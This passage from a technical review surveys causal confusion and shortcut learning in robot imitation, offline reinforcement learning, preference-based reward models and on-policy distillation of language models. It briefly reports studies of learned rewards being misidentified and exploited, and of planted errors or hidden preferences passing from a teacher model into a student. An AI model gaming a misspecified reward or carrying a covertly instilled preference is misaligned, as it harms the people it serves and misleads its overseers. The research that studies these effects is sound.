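Past-token prediction helped where past movements reveal how far the task has progressed. It didn't help with the drawers, where the arm pulls away the same way whether it found the drawer empty or failed to grasp the keys. BPP also failed when the vision-language model's output came too late or misclassified an empty-handed drop as a successful one. BPP needs no extra demonstrations, but someone has to write a suitable question for each task.

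### Plain history with enough data

Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*, asked whether researchers had given up too early on plain history as an input to policies. They trained close to 200 diffusion policies, varying the task, the amount of data, the length of the history and the network design. In simulation, they tested each policy in 200 runs but trained it only once, so luck in training could explain some of the differences between policies.

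Long histories often worked with a suitable design. In one task, the robot pushes a block to the center, moves away, and then pushes it back to the side it came from, so it has to remember which side that was. With 24 demonstrations, long-history policies did worse than short-history ones, but with 48 or more they did better. In a version where the robot grasps the block instead of pushing it, 12 demonstrations were enough. Small placement errors that would send a pushed block off course don't stop the robot from holding it.

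The three designs they compared differ in how the past frames reach the part of the network that removes the noise:

- **UNet with FiLM:** The design joins the features of all frames into one long vector, which scales and shifts the signals inside a convolutional network.
- **UNet with cross-attention:** The features of each time step stay separate, and the same kind of convolutional network learns which steps to draw on.
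- **DiT:** A transformer replaces the convolutional network.

The two UNet designs did about equally well with short histories. With long histories and little data, cross-attention did better, and the gap narrowed as the data grew. The DiT design often failed completely, even after Agarwal and colleagues enlarged it. Torne and colleagues had used a smaller version, which may explain why plain history did badly in their tests. But the design can't be the whole explanation, because the same design worked with past-token prediction. Mark and colleagues also used a transformer, configured differently, and it did not fail completely in simulation.

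When long-history policies failed at the block-pushing task, most failures came from poor pushing and few from poor memory. Policies that managed to push the block back to either side usually chose the right one. The additional frames had therefore made the basic skill harder to learn.

Agarwal and colleagues attribute the harm from long histories to overfitting, followed by covariate shift once the policy acts. On a task of placing a square nut on a peg, with 50 demonstrations and the FiLM design, longer histories reduced both training and held-out loss, yet the policy succeeded less often. Ordinary overfitting would have raised the held-out loss. De Haan and colleagues saw the same pattern in Pong.

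Their remedy for small datasets is to start training with short histories and gradually add longer ones. With half the usual data, this raised success to between 1.25 and 2 times that of the best plain-history policy, depending on the task. It needs no expert time or vision-language model.

### The frozen encoder and the marshmallows

These studies' results conflict on whether to freeze the image encoder. Torne and colleagues trained theirs on two-frame histories and then froze it, which let them store the features and train much faster. They reported no effect on success. Agarwal and colleagues found that freezing contributed to the method's success on two tasks but didn't help with pushing the block back. Without freezing, past-token prediction had limited and inconsistent benefits. Choosing among candidates had almost no effect (176 successes in 200 runs instead of 175 on one task, and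 190 instead of 188 on another). Mark and colleagues found that freezing lowered the password score from 55.5 to 43.5 percent.

Differences between tasks may explain part of the conflict. Freezing the encoder helped on tasks that a policy can solve from the latest frames, where it limits what the network can overfit to. It had no effect or hurt performance on two tasks that need memory, where the encoder may have to extract details from old frames that don't matter in the current one. However, Torne and colleagues' policies solved several memory tasks with a frozen encoder.

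The results on the marshmallow task contradict each other more directly. Mark and colleagues' plain-history policy succeeded in 25 percent of runs with 250 demonstrations. Agarwal and colleagues built their own version of the task and reached high success rates with only 100 demonstrations, testing each design in 20 runs. All three designs, including DiT, did about equally well, so the choice of architecture doesn't explain the difference.

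Agarwal and colleagues suggest that differences in robots and surroundings might explain why the two groups got different results. The groups also sampled the history differently. Mark and colleagues' policy saw four past frames, three seconds apart, while Agarwal and colleagues' saw 92 consecutive ones. A policy that sees one frame every three seconds could miss the moment when the marshmallows fall. Nobody has yet tested both kinds of sampling on the same robot, so the result shows that a policy with plain history can solve the task, but not why the earlier one failed.

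### What long chunks make up for

A short history can cause failures that look like the opposite of causal confusion. Zeng and colleagues compared policies that all predicted 15 actions but carried out between 1 and 15 of them before taking a new observation. With two frames of history and human demonstrations, carrying out an intermediate number of actions worked best. When they replaced the human with a program whose actions depended only on information in the policy's observations, taking a new observation after every action worked best.

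The reason is that people act on things that two frames don't show. If a person pauses before inserting a part, a policy that sees only two frames of a motionless arm can't tell how long the pause has lasted and may never move again. A long chunk carries the robot through the pause. Zeng and colleagues confirmed this by adding hidden pauses and repeated alignment movements to the program, after which longer chunks helped again.

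Human-gated corrections did not remove the problem. After three rounds of 40 corrections each, policies trained on the program with hidden habits still did best with longer chunks. The corrections contained the same habits, so they were just as ambiguous to a policy with two frames.

A longer history did remove it. With 16 or 20 frames, the best policies took a new observation after every one or two actions. On a real robot that tips a single pill out of a bottle, policies that took a new observation after every two actions succeeded in 50 percent of runs with 2 frames, 90 percent with 8 and 75 percent with 12. The best two-frame policy, which carried out eight actions at a time, also reached 75 percent. Each figure comes from 20 runs, so the difference between that policy's result and the 90 percent could be due to chance. Zeng and colleagues suggest that success declined at 12 frames because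 longer histories require more data.

### Training the memory separately

Two methods from autumn 2026 compress the history instead of selecting frames from it. *Workspace Models* (Dashora, Chen et al., 2026) uses vision-language models only during training, to mark the important moments and objects in the demonstrations. An encoder then learns to compress the history into one vector, from which a second network can reconstruct the marked image patches. The policy takes these vectors and the robot's joint positions as input.

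This method averaged 91.5 percent success over three simulated tasks and one real one, compared with 66.8 percent for a policy that received keyframes. Planning each chunk took 49 milliseconds instead of about 200. The keyframe policy was Dashora and colleagues' own variant of BPP, so the comparison is weaker evidence about the original. Their policies also used the FiLM design, which had put long histories at a disadvantage in Agarwal and colleagues' tests.

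Dashora and colleagues also provide the clearest evidence that coverage of histories matters. They gave the keyframe policy the exact time of each event in both training and testing, and it still made mistakes. Randomly shifting the training keyframes by a moderate amount improved success, while large shifts reduced it. Moderate shifts expose the policy to more of the histories it might encounter, without changing the network or the loss.

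In *Memory Without Curation*, Wu, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested a learned memory on π0.5 and other large robot models. They first trained the memory to reconstruct past images, actions and joint positions and to estimate how much of the task was complete, then trained it together with the policy. On nine simulated tasks that need memory, π0.5 alone succeeded in 25.4 percent of runs. Adding a memory trained only to predict actions raised this to 50.8 percent, and pretraining the memory raised it to 72.7 percent.

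That last gain of 22 points came from the same demonstrations with a different training objective, so Mark and colleagues went too far in ruling out the loss function. In their failed experiment, the encoder had to produce only a single number, which it could get from a misleading cue. An encoder that has to reconstruct the whole history is less able to rely on such a cue.

In one of Wu and colleagues' tests, set in simulated kitchens, giving the model extra past frames improved performance by about 15 percent on tasks that need memory but reduced it by 22 percent on the others. The learned memory improved performance on the memory tasks without reducing it on the others.

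### Do policies still copy?

Repeating the last action no longer seems to be the main failure. In Wu and colleagues' tests, adding past actions to a memory that held only images raised success from 60.6 percent to 68.4 percent. If knowledge of past actions were harmful in itself, success should have fallen. This strengthens the case against remedies that erase such information when a task needs it.

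But policies can still replay longer stretches of behavior. Mark and colleagues' plain-history policy sometimes carried its empty gripper to the bowl and released nothing, or tried to grasp again when it already held marshmallows. In both cases it followed the usual order of the demonstrations and ignored what the camera showed, which is causal confusion over a longer time span.

Held-out error reveals this kind of dependence no better than it did in 2019. *WorldToken* (2026) trained policies with 1, 2, 5 or 10 frames. Policies with more frames predicted actions more accurately, but those with 5 frames succeeded most often. Shortening the history of a policy trained on 10 frames reduced its success, but training policies on short histories from the start recovered much of the loss. The 10-frame policies had learned to depend on old frames for decisions that often didn't require them.

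## What can be done in offline reinforcement learning?

Most of the policies discussed so far learned only from an expert's actions. Some datasets also record a reward after each step. *Offline reinforcement learning* uses these rewards to look for better actions than the recorded ones, without further interaction with the environment. Causal confusion can still occur, because a learner can credit a reward to something that accompanies it but doesn't cause it, such as the corner where the cheese always was in the earlier maze example.

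Most such learners estimate a *value function* Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible from then on. *Q-learning* takes a recorded transition, which consists of a state s, an action a, a reward r and the next state s′, and moves Q(s, a) toward the target

y = r + γ max_a′ Q(s′, a′)

Here γ is slightly below 1, so later rewards count a little less. The gap between y and Q(s, a) is the prediction error. The maximum causes trouble offline. If the network overrates an action that nobody tried in s′, the maximum selects that action, and no new experience corrects the mistake. *Conservative Q-learning* (CQL) therefore adds a penalty, with weight α, that lowers the values of other actions relative to the recorded one:

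½ (y − Q(s, a))² + α [log Σ_a′ exp Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The term in square brackets is also the logarithmic cloning loss of a policy that picks each action with probability proportional to exp Q. CQL can therefore learn a shortcut that predicts the demonstrator's action, as well as one that predicts the reward.

### Replaying the informative transitions

Training normally draws transitions from the dataset uniformly, so rare ones seldom come up. Gupta, Rudner and colleagues (2023), in *Can Active Sampling Reduce Causal Confusion in Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, tested whether drawing some transitions more often helps. One of their scores for choosing transitions is the prediction error. The other is the disagreement within an ensemble of Q-networks, which they measure by the variance of the *advantage*, meaning how much better an action is than the network's average for that state:

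A_i(s, a) = Q_i(s, a) − Σ_a′ p_i(a′ | s) Q_i(s, a′)

score(s, a) = Var_i [A_i(s, a)]

Here i indexes the networks, and p_i(a′ | s) is proportional to exp Q_i(s, a′). Subtracting the average matters because two networks can rank actions identically while their Q-values differ by a constant. If one network assigns 10 to "go" and 8 to "stop", and another assigns them 5 and 3, "go" has an advantage of 0.24 in both and the variance is zero. If the second network's two values are swapped, its advantage for "go" becomes −1.76 and the variance rises to 1.

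The method has four steps:

1. Train the ensemble with uniform sampling for one pass through the data, since the disagreement of untrained networks means little.
2. Score every transition, using either the recorded action or the one the network rates highest.
3. Draw transitions with probability proportional to their scores, and train on them with CQL.
4. Recompute the scores every few training steps.

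Density-ratio reweighting in imitation needs a simulator, but this method needs only the dataset. Nobody has to know what the shortcut is either.

### A traffic light, a maze and a racing game

In Traffic-World, an agent moves along a row of grid cells behind other cars and has to pass a traffic light. A tile in the corner of the image acts like a brake light, turning yellow whenever the car in front is stopped or blocked. Obeying the tile is the right choice in 98 percent of the data. The test scenes include the exceptions, such as a red light with no car ahead.

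With uniform sampling, an agent that saw the tile needed about four times as many training steps as one that didn't, but it eventually reached the same solution. With active sampling, agents that saw the tile learned about as fast as an agent that didn't see it and was trained with uniform sampling. Results with the prediction-error score varied widely between runs.

Gupta and colleagues checked whether the networks had all learned the same shortcut by looking at frames where the tile is yellow but the demonstrator moves forward. After the initial uniform training, these frames had disagreement scores around the 98th percentile of the dataset, so the networks were not all relying on the tile.

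The maze experiment used 6,000 recorded episodes with the goal in the upper right corner and 200 with the goal in a random place. (The paper's appendix swaps the two counts.) On new mazes with random goals, active sampling reached uniform sampling's best reward in half the training steps, but the two methods' final rewards were similar. The weaker agents could still reach the corner of difficult mazes, so they had learned to navigate but not to head for the goal. On mazes with the goal in the corner, performance leveled off after 10,000 to 20,000 steps. An engineer who tested mainly on such mazes would probably have stopped training then, while the uniformly trained agent was still confused.

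Gupta and colleagues also used a more realistic dataset, training CQL on 20 Atari games with and without the previous action drawn on the screen. Causal confusion appeared in only a few games. Rewards may offer some protection, since repeating an action lowers the score when it leads to a crash, but they didn't train behavioral cloning policies on the same data for comparison. They then studied Enduro, a racing game where displaying the previous action consistently slowed learning and lowered the final reward. Active sampling raised the highest reward in Enduro by about 40 percent. It also did better with 70 percent of the data than uniform sampling did with all of it.

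They also tested whether better estimates of disagreement help. They trained an ensemble of three networks and an ensemble of ten on the same transitions, with only one of the ensembles choosing the transitions. Both ensembles learned faster when the larger one chose. The benefit therefore depends on which transitions the method selects, and a larger ensemble selects better ones.

Active sampling takes no expert time, but repeatedly scoring the whole dataset takes computation. In Enduro, updating only the scores of the transitions just drawn took less computation per step but doubled the number of training steps. In the maze, sampling by disagreement still reached uniform sampling's best reward in less time overall.

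### When the data contain no exceptions

A sampling rule only changes the weights w_i in the training loss Σ w_i ℓ_i(Q), where ℓ_i is the loss on transition i. If the goal is in the corner in every recorded maze, a value function that depends on the goal's position and one that depends on the corner can give the same value to every action in every recorded state. Each ℓ_i is then the same for both functions, so their total losses are equal whatever the weights. Disagreement scores can't help either, because networks that differ only in this way agree on every recorded transition.

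In the maze dataset, 200 episodes, or 3.2 percent, have random goals. If a sampling rule drew half of its episodes from these, their share would grow about 16-fold. Without them, the rule would have no random-goal episodes to sample more often, just as DAgger can't remove a proxy that holds in every training environment.

### Newer evidence on sampling

*Diversity-Aware Experience Replay via Statistical Leverage Scores* (Saxena and Scheinker, 2026) weakens the case for using prediction error. The paper reports training on two fixed datasets with rare but important cases. In a grid world, 5 percent of transitions came from a side room and the corridor leading out of it. In a simulated task where a robot arm pushes a disk to a goal, 950 episodes allowed a straight push and 35 required going around an obstacle. The table shows success on the rare cases, averaged over 20 training runs.

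| Transitions used for training | Side room and corridor | Pushing around the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 88.2% | 49% |
| Weighted by prediction error | 88.8% | 51% |
| Half from the most unusual tenth of transitions | 97.8% | 45% |
| Half from the most unusual tenth of 24-step windows | not reported | 69% |
| Half from the known rare cases | 98.7% | 74% |

The method in the third row scores a transition by how far its most heavy-tailed feature is from the average. This works in the grid, where the side room has unusual coordinates. It fails for the arm, where only the combination of object, goal and obstacle positions is unusual. Frames that contradict a shortcut are also often rare combinations of common features. In Traffic-World, a yellow tile and an open road are both common, but they rarely occur together.

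The fourth row describes where the goal is relative to the object over a short stretch of behavior, and uses a distance that accounts for correlations between features. Such a distance helps because it is larger for unusual combinations of features. If two features have a correlation of 0.9, a case with both one standard deviation above average has a squared distance of 1.05, while a case with one above and the other below has a squared distance of 20. However, someone has to choose a suitable description of the task. Neither experiment included a planted nuisance feature, so the results concern learning from rare cases in general. Saxena and Scheinker didn't test ensemble disagreement, the other score that Gupta and colleagues used.

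They do clear up a technical point. Many methods that sample by priority divide each transition's loss by its sampling probability p_i to keep training unbiased. With N transitions, the average gradient is then

Σ p_i × (1 / (N p_i)) ∇ℓ_i = (1/N) Σ ∇ℓ_i

The correction gives the same gradient as uniform sampling, so it cancels the extra weight on rare cases. Gupta and colleagues also found that training worked better without the correction.

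Korniak, Czarnecki and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Non-Uniform Replay Matter in Reinforcement Learning?*, studied learners that keep collecting data. They found that favoring certain transitions helped mainly when training reused each transition only a few times. Offline training usually reuses its data many times, so this finding fits the maze result, where active sampling saved time but barely changed the final reward. It doesn't fit the higher reward in Enduro. However, the study mostly tested favoring recent data, which has no obvious counterpart in a fixed dataset.

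### Rewards learned from preferences

When nobody can write down a reward, a model can learn one from people's choices between pairs of recordings. A standard model assumes that a person prefers recording B to recording A with probability

exp r(B) / (exp r(A) + exp r(B))

where r is the total learned reward of a recording. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, trained reward models on 52,326 simulated comparisons for each of three robot tasks, then trained policies to maximize the learned rewards.

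| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new comparisons | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In nearly all the feeding recordings, the spoon approached from in front of the face. The reward model learned to favor a smaller signed difference between the spoon and mouth positions, instead of a smaller distance, so the robot moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head. Each learned reward was higher for the failing policy than for the successful one, so poor policy training does not explain the failure. Removing irrelevant inputs helped a lot in the reaching task but not in feeding, where the misleading feature was a real cause that the model used in the wrong way. Noise in the preferences also made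 policies much worse while test accuracy stayed high.

Asking people for more informative comparisons can help. To study reward confusion, Chen and colleagues built six grid tasks with planted shortcuts. In some of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when the agent moves, so still water usually means the agent has reached the goal and stopped. Their method picks the recording whose rank would reveal the most about the reward, then asks a person to place it in an ordered list. Each placement implies a comparison with every recording already in the list. With the same number of questions, the average return on a task with lava rose from 8.70 to 17.65, mainly because fewer runs learned the wrong goal. The statistical evidence is weak because each task had only five runs.

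Later work has moved from diagnosing these shortcuts to adding the missing information. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) takes a short reason with each preference, such as "avoids collisions", and trains the model to score recordings by features related to that reason. It reports up to 1.5 times the accuracy of other methods when correlations change, and up to twice the policy performance on new tasks. For language models, Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, penalize correlations between the reward and several listed shortcuts at once, such as an answer's length and tone. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) instead generates answers in which a relevant quality changes while the irrelevant ones stay the same, which creates the exceptions that the original data lack.

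### When the records omit a cause of both action and reward

Hidden confounders are a harder problem, and *Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Actions Under Unmeasured Confounding* (2025) points out that offline data can't verify their absence. Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a Pong player who hits the ball to the center only when the opponent is stuck in a corner. If the recordings don't show the opponent, center shots look better than they are. Li and colleagues therefore replace Q with a lower bound L that holds whatever the hidden cause is:

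L(s, a) = P(a | s) [R(s, a) + γ E(max_a′ L(s′, a′) | s, a)] + P(not a | s) [r_min + γ min_s′ max_a′ L(s′, a′)]

R(s, a) is the average recorded reward, and r_min is the lowest possible reward. The bound uses the recorded average for the share of cases in which the demonstrator chose a, and r_min for the rest. Suppose the player hits to the center in 10 percent of cases and always scores, and hits to a corner in the other 90 percent and scores 80 percent of the time. Counting only the immediate point, the recorded averages are 1 for the center and 0.8 for the corner, but the lower bounds are 0.1 and 0.72, so the learner correctly chooses the corner.

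On 12 Atari games with parts of the screen hidden from the learner, this method averaged 1.04 on a scale where random play scores 0 and the demonstrator scores 1. Ordinary deep Q-learning from the same kind of data scored 0.10. The demonstrator kept supplying new data during training, so the dataset was not fixed. The ordinary learners had no penalty on untried actions, while the method's bound lowers the value of any action the demonstrator rarely chose, much as CQL does, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from handling the hidden cause. The bound also becomes loose when the demonstrator spreads its choices over many actions.

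*Counterfactual Rollouts for Offline Contrastive Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies similar worst-case reasoning to reaching goals, and reports that its method is more robust in maze-style navigation than methods that ignore confounding. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (Liao, Ren and Yang, 2026) instead estimates the true effects of actions by combining several datasets that contain instrumental variables or proxies for the hidden cause. These estimates can be more precise than a worst-case bound, but only if the assumed causal graph is right and the datasets together contain enough information about the setting where the policy will act.

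## Do the remedies carry over to large pretrained robot and language models?

Today's large robot models are mostly *vision-language-action models*, which take camera images and a verbal instruction and output robot actions. They learn from very large collections of demonstrations. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) found that, despite their size, these collections create new shortcuts because of how they are built. Open X-Embodiment (OXE), a public collection of over a million episodes, combines many smaller datasets, each recorded independently in a narrow range of scenes. In a simulator, Xing and colleagues told three policies trained on OXE to put a spoon on a towel, a task from one of these datasets. All three consistently went to pick up a Coke can instead, a task found only in a different dataset.

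Suppose two datasets share no tasks and no camera angles, and task and angle are independent within each. The angle still reveals which dataset a frame comes from, and therefore something about the task. Xing and colleagues measure this link between the task u and the angle v by their mutual information I, scaled by their entropies H:

2 I(u, v) / (H(u) + H(v)) = 4 / (4 + C)

Here C adds up the entropies of task and angle within each dataset, in bits. With one task and one angle per dataset, C is 0 and the measure is 1, so the angle completely determines the task. With four equally likely tasks and four angles per dataset, C is 8 and the measure falls to 1/3. The angle still provides one bit, but the policy needs two more to choose among four tasks, so it has to use the instruction. Variety within each dataset therefore makes the shortcut insufficient, but removing it requires datasets that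 overlap.

Xing and colleagues tested this on a real robot arm with π0, a pretrained vision-language-action model. They fine-tuned the model on two objects, each with its own instruction and camera position, and then swapped the camera positions. People scored how much the policy followed the camera position instead of the instruction.

| Fine-tuning data | Shortcut score | Success with swapped cameras |
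|---|---|---|
| Two objects, one camera each | 0.6 | 20% |
| Plus a third object filmed from both cameras | 0 | 75% |
| Plus generated images from the other camera | 0.15 | 55% |

Adding the third object worked even though the new demonstrations never showed the original two from the other camera. But more variety can also hurt performance. When Xing and colleagues gave every task its own camera angle in simulation, raising the number of angles from 2 to 10, a smaller model's success on swapped pairs fell to zero because each angle again identified a task.

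Generated video can supply some of the missing demonstrations. In *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization*, Tong, Chen and colleagues (2025) changed backgrounds and lighting in recorded videos and report that success in unfamiliar conditions improved by over 54 percent. However, too much synthetic video made training unstable, and each fine-tuning run of π0 took about 400 GPU-hours.

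### Changing one input at a time

Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, used the same kind of swap to compare models. In training, each of two simulated tasks had its own camera angle. When the angles were swapped, π0 attempted the task paired with that angle in training in 99 percent of runs, and the newer π0.5 did so in every run. SmolVLA, a much smaller model, never took this shortcut, but it completed only 10 percent of the swapped runs. When they replaced SmolVLA's vision-language model with the one that had the best general benchmark scores, it often took the shortcut and rarely succeeded. So neither larger size nor better general benchmark scores kept a policy from taking the shortcut.

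The swap works as a test because it intervenes on the policy's inputs. If we change the instruction and keep the image fixed, any change in the action must come from the instruction. De Haan and colleagues used interventions to discover what the expert responds to, whereas the designers here already knew that the instruction should decide the task and wanted to find out what the policy responds to.

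Gerigk and colleagues also apply this test inside the network, without running the robot. They draw a line between the network's average internal states for the two training pairs, then measure how far each input moves the state along that line:

language share = |S_L| / (|S_L| + |S_V|)

S_L is how far the state moves when the instruction is swapped and the image stays fixed. S_V is how far it moves when the visual cue is swapped and the instruction stays fixed. If the instruction moves the state by 2 units and the cue by 6, the language share is 0.25. S_L comes from a clean intervention, since the network processes the same image under both instructions. S_V compares averages over two sets of recordings, so it also includes the effect of any other difference between the sets.

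A high language share doesn't guarantee that a model will avoid the shortcut. When Gerigk and colleagues penalized attention to the image, the share rose above 90 percent in every model they evaluated, but π0 still took the shortcut in 68 percent of swapped runs and π0.5 in 79 percent.

Their own remedy, *task scrubbing*, resembles the adversary that Wen and colleagues used against copied actions. A classifier tries to identify the task from the image features, and training changes those features so that the classifier fails. The table shows results before and after scrubbing, as percentages averaged over three training runs.

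| Model | Success, swapped pairs | Shortcut rate, swapped pairs | Success, training pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 0 → 48 | 99 → 0 | 70 → 69 |
| π0.5 | 0 → 28 | 100 → 28 | 66 → 45 |
| SmolVLA | 10 → 73 | 0 → 0 | 62 → 74 |
| MiniVLA | 0 → 26 | 100 → 0 | 50 → 44 |

One of the three π0.5 runs kept a shortcut rate of about 90 percent. In a test on a real robot, cup color and background both matched the task during training. Scrubbing raised a SmolVLA variant's success on swapped pairs from 0 to 100 percent, in 40 trials of one trained model. The features still contained the task's identity after training, so scrubbing seems to work by making the visual cue unstable while the policy learns, so that the instruction is the easier signal to use.

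Scrubbing needs no new demonstrations, but does need task labels. Gerigk and colleagues also chose the scrubbing strength based on success on swapped pairs, which requires knowing the cue in advance. They tested only two tasks at a time.

### A stronger model as the expert

For language models, the closest relative of DAgger is *on-policy distillation*, in which a stronger model (the teacher) corrects text that a weaker one (the student) wrote. Ordinary distillation trains the student on the teacher's own answers, so it is behavior cloning. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, trace the on-policy version to DAgger and the T²ε bound. The steps correspond as follows:

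1. **Run the learner.** The student answers a prompt. Each state is the prompt plus the text so far, and each action is the next token, which is a word or part of one.
2. **Query the expert.** The teacher gives its own probabilities for the next token at every position, including those after a mistake.
3. **Retrain.** An update moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's.
4. **Repeat.** The updated student writes new answers.

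A common loss for an answer y of L tokens to a prompt x is

(1/L) Σ_t KL(π_S(· | x, y_<t) ‖ π_T(· | x, y_<t))

where π_S is the student, π_T the teacher, and y_<t the text before token t. Unlike DAgger, this procedure usually trains on fresh answers and doesn't keep the old ones. Ross and colleagues' argument can allow for that, because taking one gradient step per round also has vanishing regret under the same convexity assumption.

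Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* also credits DAgger. The method learns with less compute than reinforcement learning because it gives feedback on every token, whereas reinforcement learning typically gives one reward for a whole answer. According to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), the Qwen3 developers got better results with on-policy distillation than with reinforcement learning, using about a tenth of the GPU-hours. Maginative's *Thinking Machines Claims 30x Cost Cut for Training AI Models* reports 1,800 GPU-hours for a math model, compared with 17,920 for reinforcement learning.

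*Do As I Do, Not As I Say* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested something those comparisons didn't, whether on-policy distillation, in which the teacher labels the student's states, is better than cloning the teacher. The student was a small model that answers questions about images, and the teacher was four times its size. On questions about charts, where the teacher finished 99 percent of its answers, distillation with 300 questions reached 82.6 percent accuracy. Cloning the teacher's correct answers reached 79.9 percent with the same questions and 84.0 percent with 3,000. But the cloned model had trained for too long on the 300 questions. With a better training length, it came within 1.1 points of distillation, a gap that could be chance.

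On geometry problems, the teacher ran out of space before answering 22 percent of the time, and distillation did worse. The table shows results with 900 training problems.

| Training | Finished answers | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's correct answers | 76% | 48% |
| Teacher's finished answers, right or wrong | 74% | 47% |
| All the teacher's answers | 69% | 44% |
| On-policy distillation | 63% | 40% |
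| Correct answers first, then on-policy distillation | 62% | 42% |

The last row shows that distillation undid what the student had already learned about finishing. Allowing longer answers didn't help, and the gap between distillation and cloning widened. When the teacher took over after 256 tokens, it finished only 34 percent of the distilled student's failed answers, compared with 90 percent of the answers the student had finished itself. DAgger's guarantee is useful only if the expert can recover from the learner's mistakes, and here the teacher often couldn't. Yang and colleagues note that they haven't proved that the teacher's behavior in these states is the cause.

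However, the teacher doesn't always have to be right, since *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* (2026) found that distillation from a teacher with extra training still worked on problems the teacher couldn't solve. Giving the teacher more information can even hurt. In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) had each model act as its own teacher, with the solution visible to the teacher, and accuracy on competition math fell by up to 17 percent in relative terms.

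### Which of the teacher's errors reach the student?

When the expert is a model, labeling takes computation instead of human hours, but the model may rely on shortcuts of its own. In the brake-light example, a model that also relied on the light would output "don't brake" when a pedestrian was ahead and the light was off, and more queries would only reinforce the mistake.

In *ErrOPD*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) planted a known error to measure how errors spread from teacher to student. They trained teachers to leave the last of eight items off a list in about 20 percent of outputs, an error the students almost never made before training. How much the error spread depended on the direction of the KL divergence. *Forward KL* trains the student toward tokens the teacher would choose, as DAgger's labels do. *Reverse KL*, the version in the loss above, grades tokens the student chose. After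 42 training steps, forward KL had raised the students' error rate by 13 to 23 percentage points, and reverse KL by less than 0.05 points.

If the teacher makes the error with probability q and the student with probability p, the log-odds of the student's error change at a rate of roughly

- Forward KL: 2η(q − p)
- Reverse KL: 2η p(1 − p)(logit q − logit p)

where η is the learning rate and logit p is log(p / (1 − p)). With q = 0.2 and p = 0.0007, these are 0.4η and 0.008η, a fiftyfold difference. The formulas correctly predicted which version would pass on the error, but not how fast.

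Reverse KL only delays such errors. With one student model, 3 of 8 runs picked up the error over 210 steps. When students of that model already made the error in 0.11 percent of outputs, they adopted it within 42 steps. Tests that always take the most likely token did not detect the error in this model, so Li and colleagues recommend testing on randomly sampled outputs.

Applying these results to shortcuts is extrapolation, because an omitted item is an error in the output, while a shortcut is a response to the wrong input. If the same mechanism holds, reverse KL would also be slow to teach a student the right action where the student's shortcut makes that action very rare. Li and colleagues leave open whether reverse KL delays good behavior in this way.

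Jiang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Teachers Mislead*, come closer to testing for shortcuts. Their method, SA-OPD, computes the log-ratio of the student's and teacher's probabilities for each token, then repeats the calculation with the prompt deleted and the student's answer unchanged. For example, if the student gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.02, the log-ratio is 3.2. If the probabilities without the prompt are 0.45 and 0.02, the log-ratio is 3.1. The large gap between student and teacher then barely depends on the prompt, so the method drops that token from training.

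Average scores rose from 50.5 to 54.0 on visual understanding, from 60.4 to 63.5 on visual reasoning and from 28.5 to 30.4 on math. Dropping the same share of tokens at random gave little or no benefit on the two benchmarks where Jiang and colleagues tried it. But deleting the whole prompt can't show which part of it the teacher used. A teacher that relied on the brake light would pass this test, because its response would change once the light was gone.

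Distillation can also pass on a bias unrelated to the training task. *Distill to Detect* (2026) describes giving a teacher a hidden preference through its instructions, then distilling the teacher into a student on number sequences. On-policy distillation instilled the preference with substantially fewer samples than training on fixed teacher outputs.

### Calling the teacher under a budget

Queries to a large commercial model cost money, so Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When and What to Teach*, ration them for web agents, which complete tasks by clicking and typing in a browser. The student was a small open model and the teacher was GPT-4o, released in 2024. Tasks arrived one at a time, and only the student's first attempt counted. After a failure, the method works as follows:

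1. Find similar past failures and calculate how often the teacher succeeded on them, giving closer matches more weight.
2. Skip the query if this rate is below a threshold of 30 or 35 percent, unless there are too few similar cases to judge.
3. Otherwise, have the teacher attempt the whole task from the start.
4. If the teacher succeeds, keep the few steps of its attempt that the student finds least likely, and the few steps of the failed attempt that the student is most likely to repeat.
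5. Train the student to prefer the teacher's steps.

The robot methods queried the teacher when the student was uncertain or in trouble, while this method also takes into account whether the teacher is likely to succeed. Unlike in DAgger, the teacher never labels the states the student reached. Zhang and colleagues tested the method with DPO and SimPO, two training objectives that use pairs of better and worse attempts. The table compares querying after every failure with the full method.

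| Benchmark and objective | Tasks solved | Teacher calls | Training compute (PFLOPs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniWoB, DPO | 37.5 → 40.5 of 125 | 87 → 65 | 16.7 → 8.5 |
| MiniWoB, SimPO | 44.5 → 40.5 of 125 | 76.5 → 63.5 | 10.9 → 5.9 |
| TimeWarp, DPO | 41 → 39 of 150 | 105 → 76.5 | 60.3 → 20.4 |
| TimeWarp, SimPO | 50 → 46 of 150 | 97.5 → 77 | 38.0 → 19.9 |

On average, the method saved 22.6 percent of teacher calls and 52.1 percent of training compute, but it solved slightly fewer tasks in three of the four comparisons. Without any teaching, the student solved 30 tasks on MiniWoB and 14 on TimeWarp. After cloning the teacher's successful attempts, it solved 29 and 17, so learning from its own failures helped it much more. Zhang and colleagues didn't test for causal confusion, since they planted no shortcut and didn't check what the agents responded to.

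### Has anyone searched for causes at this scale?

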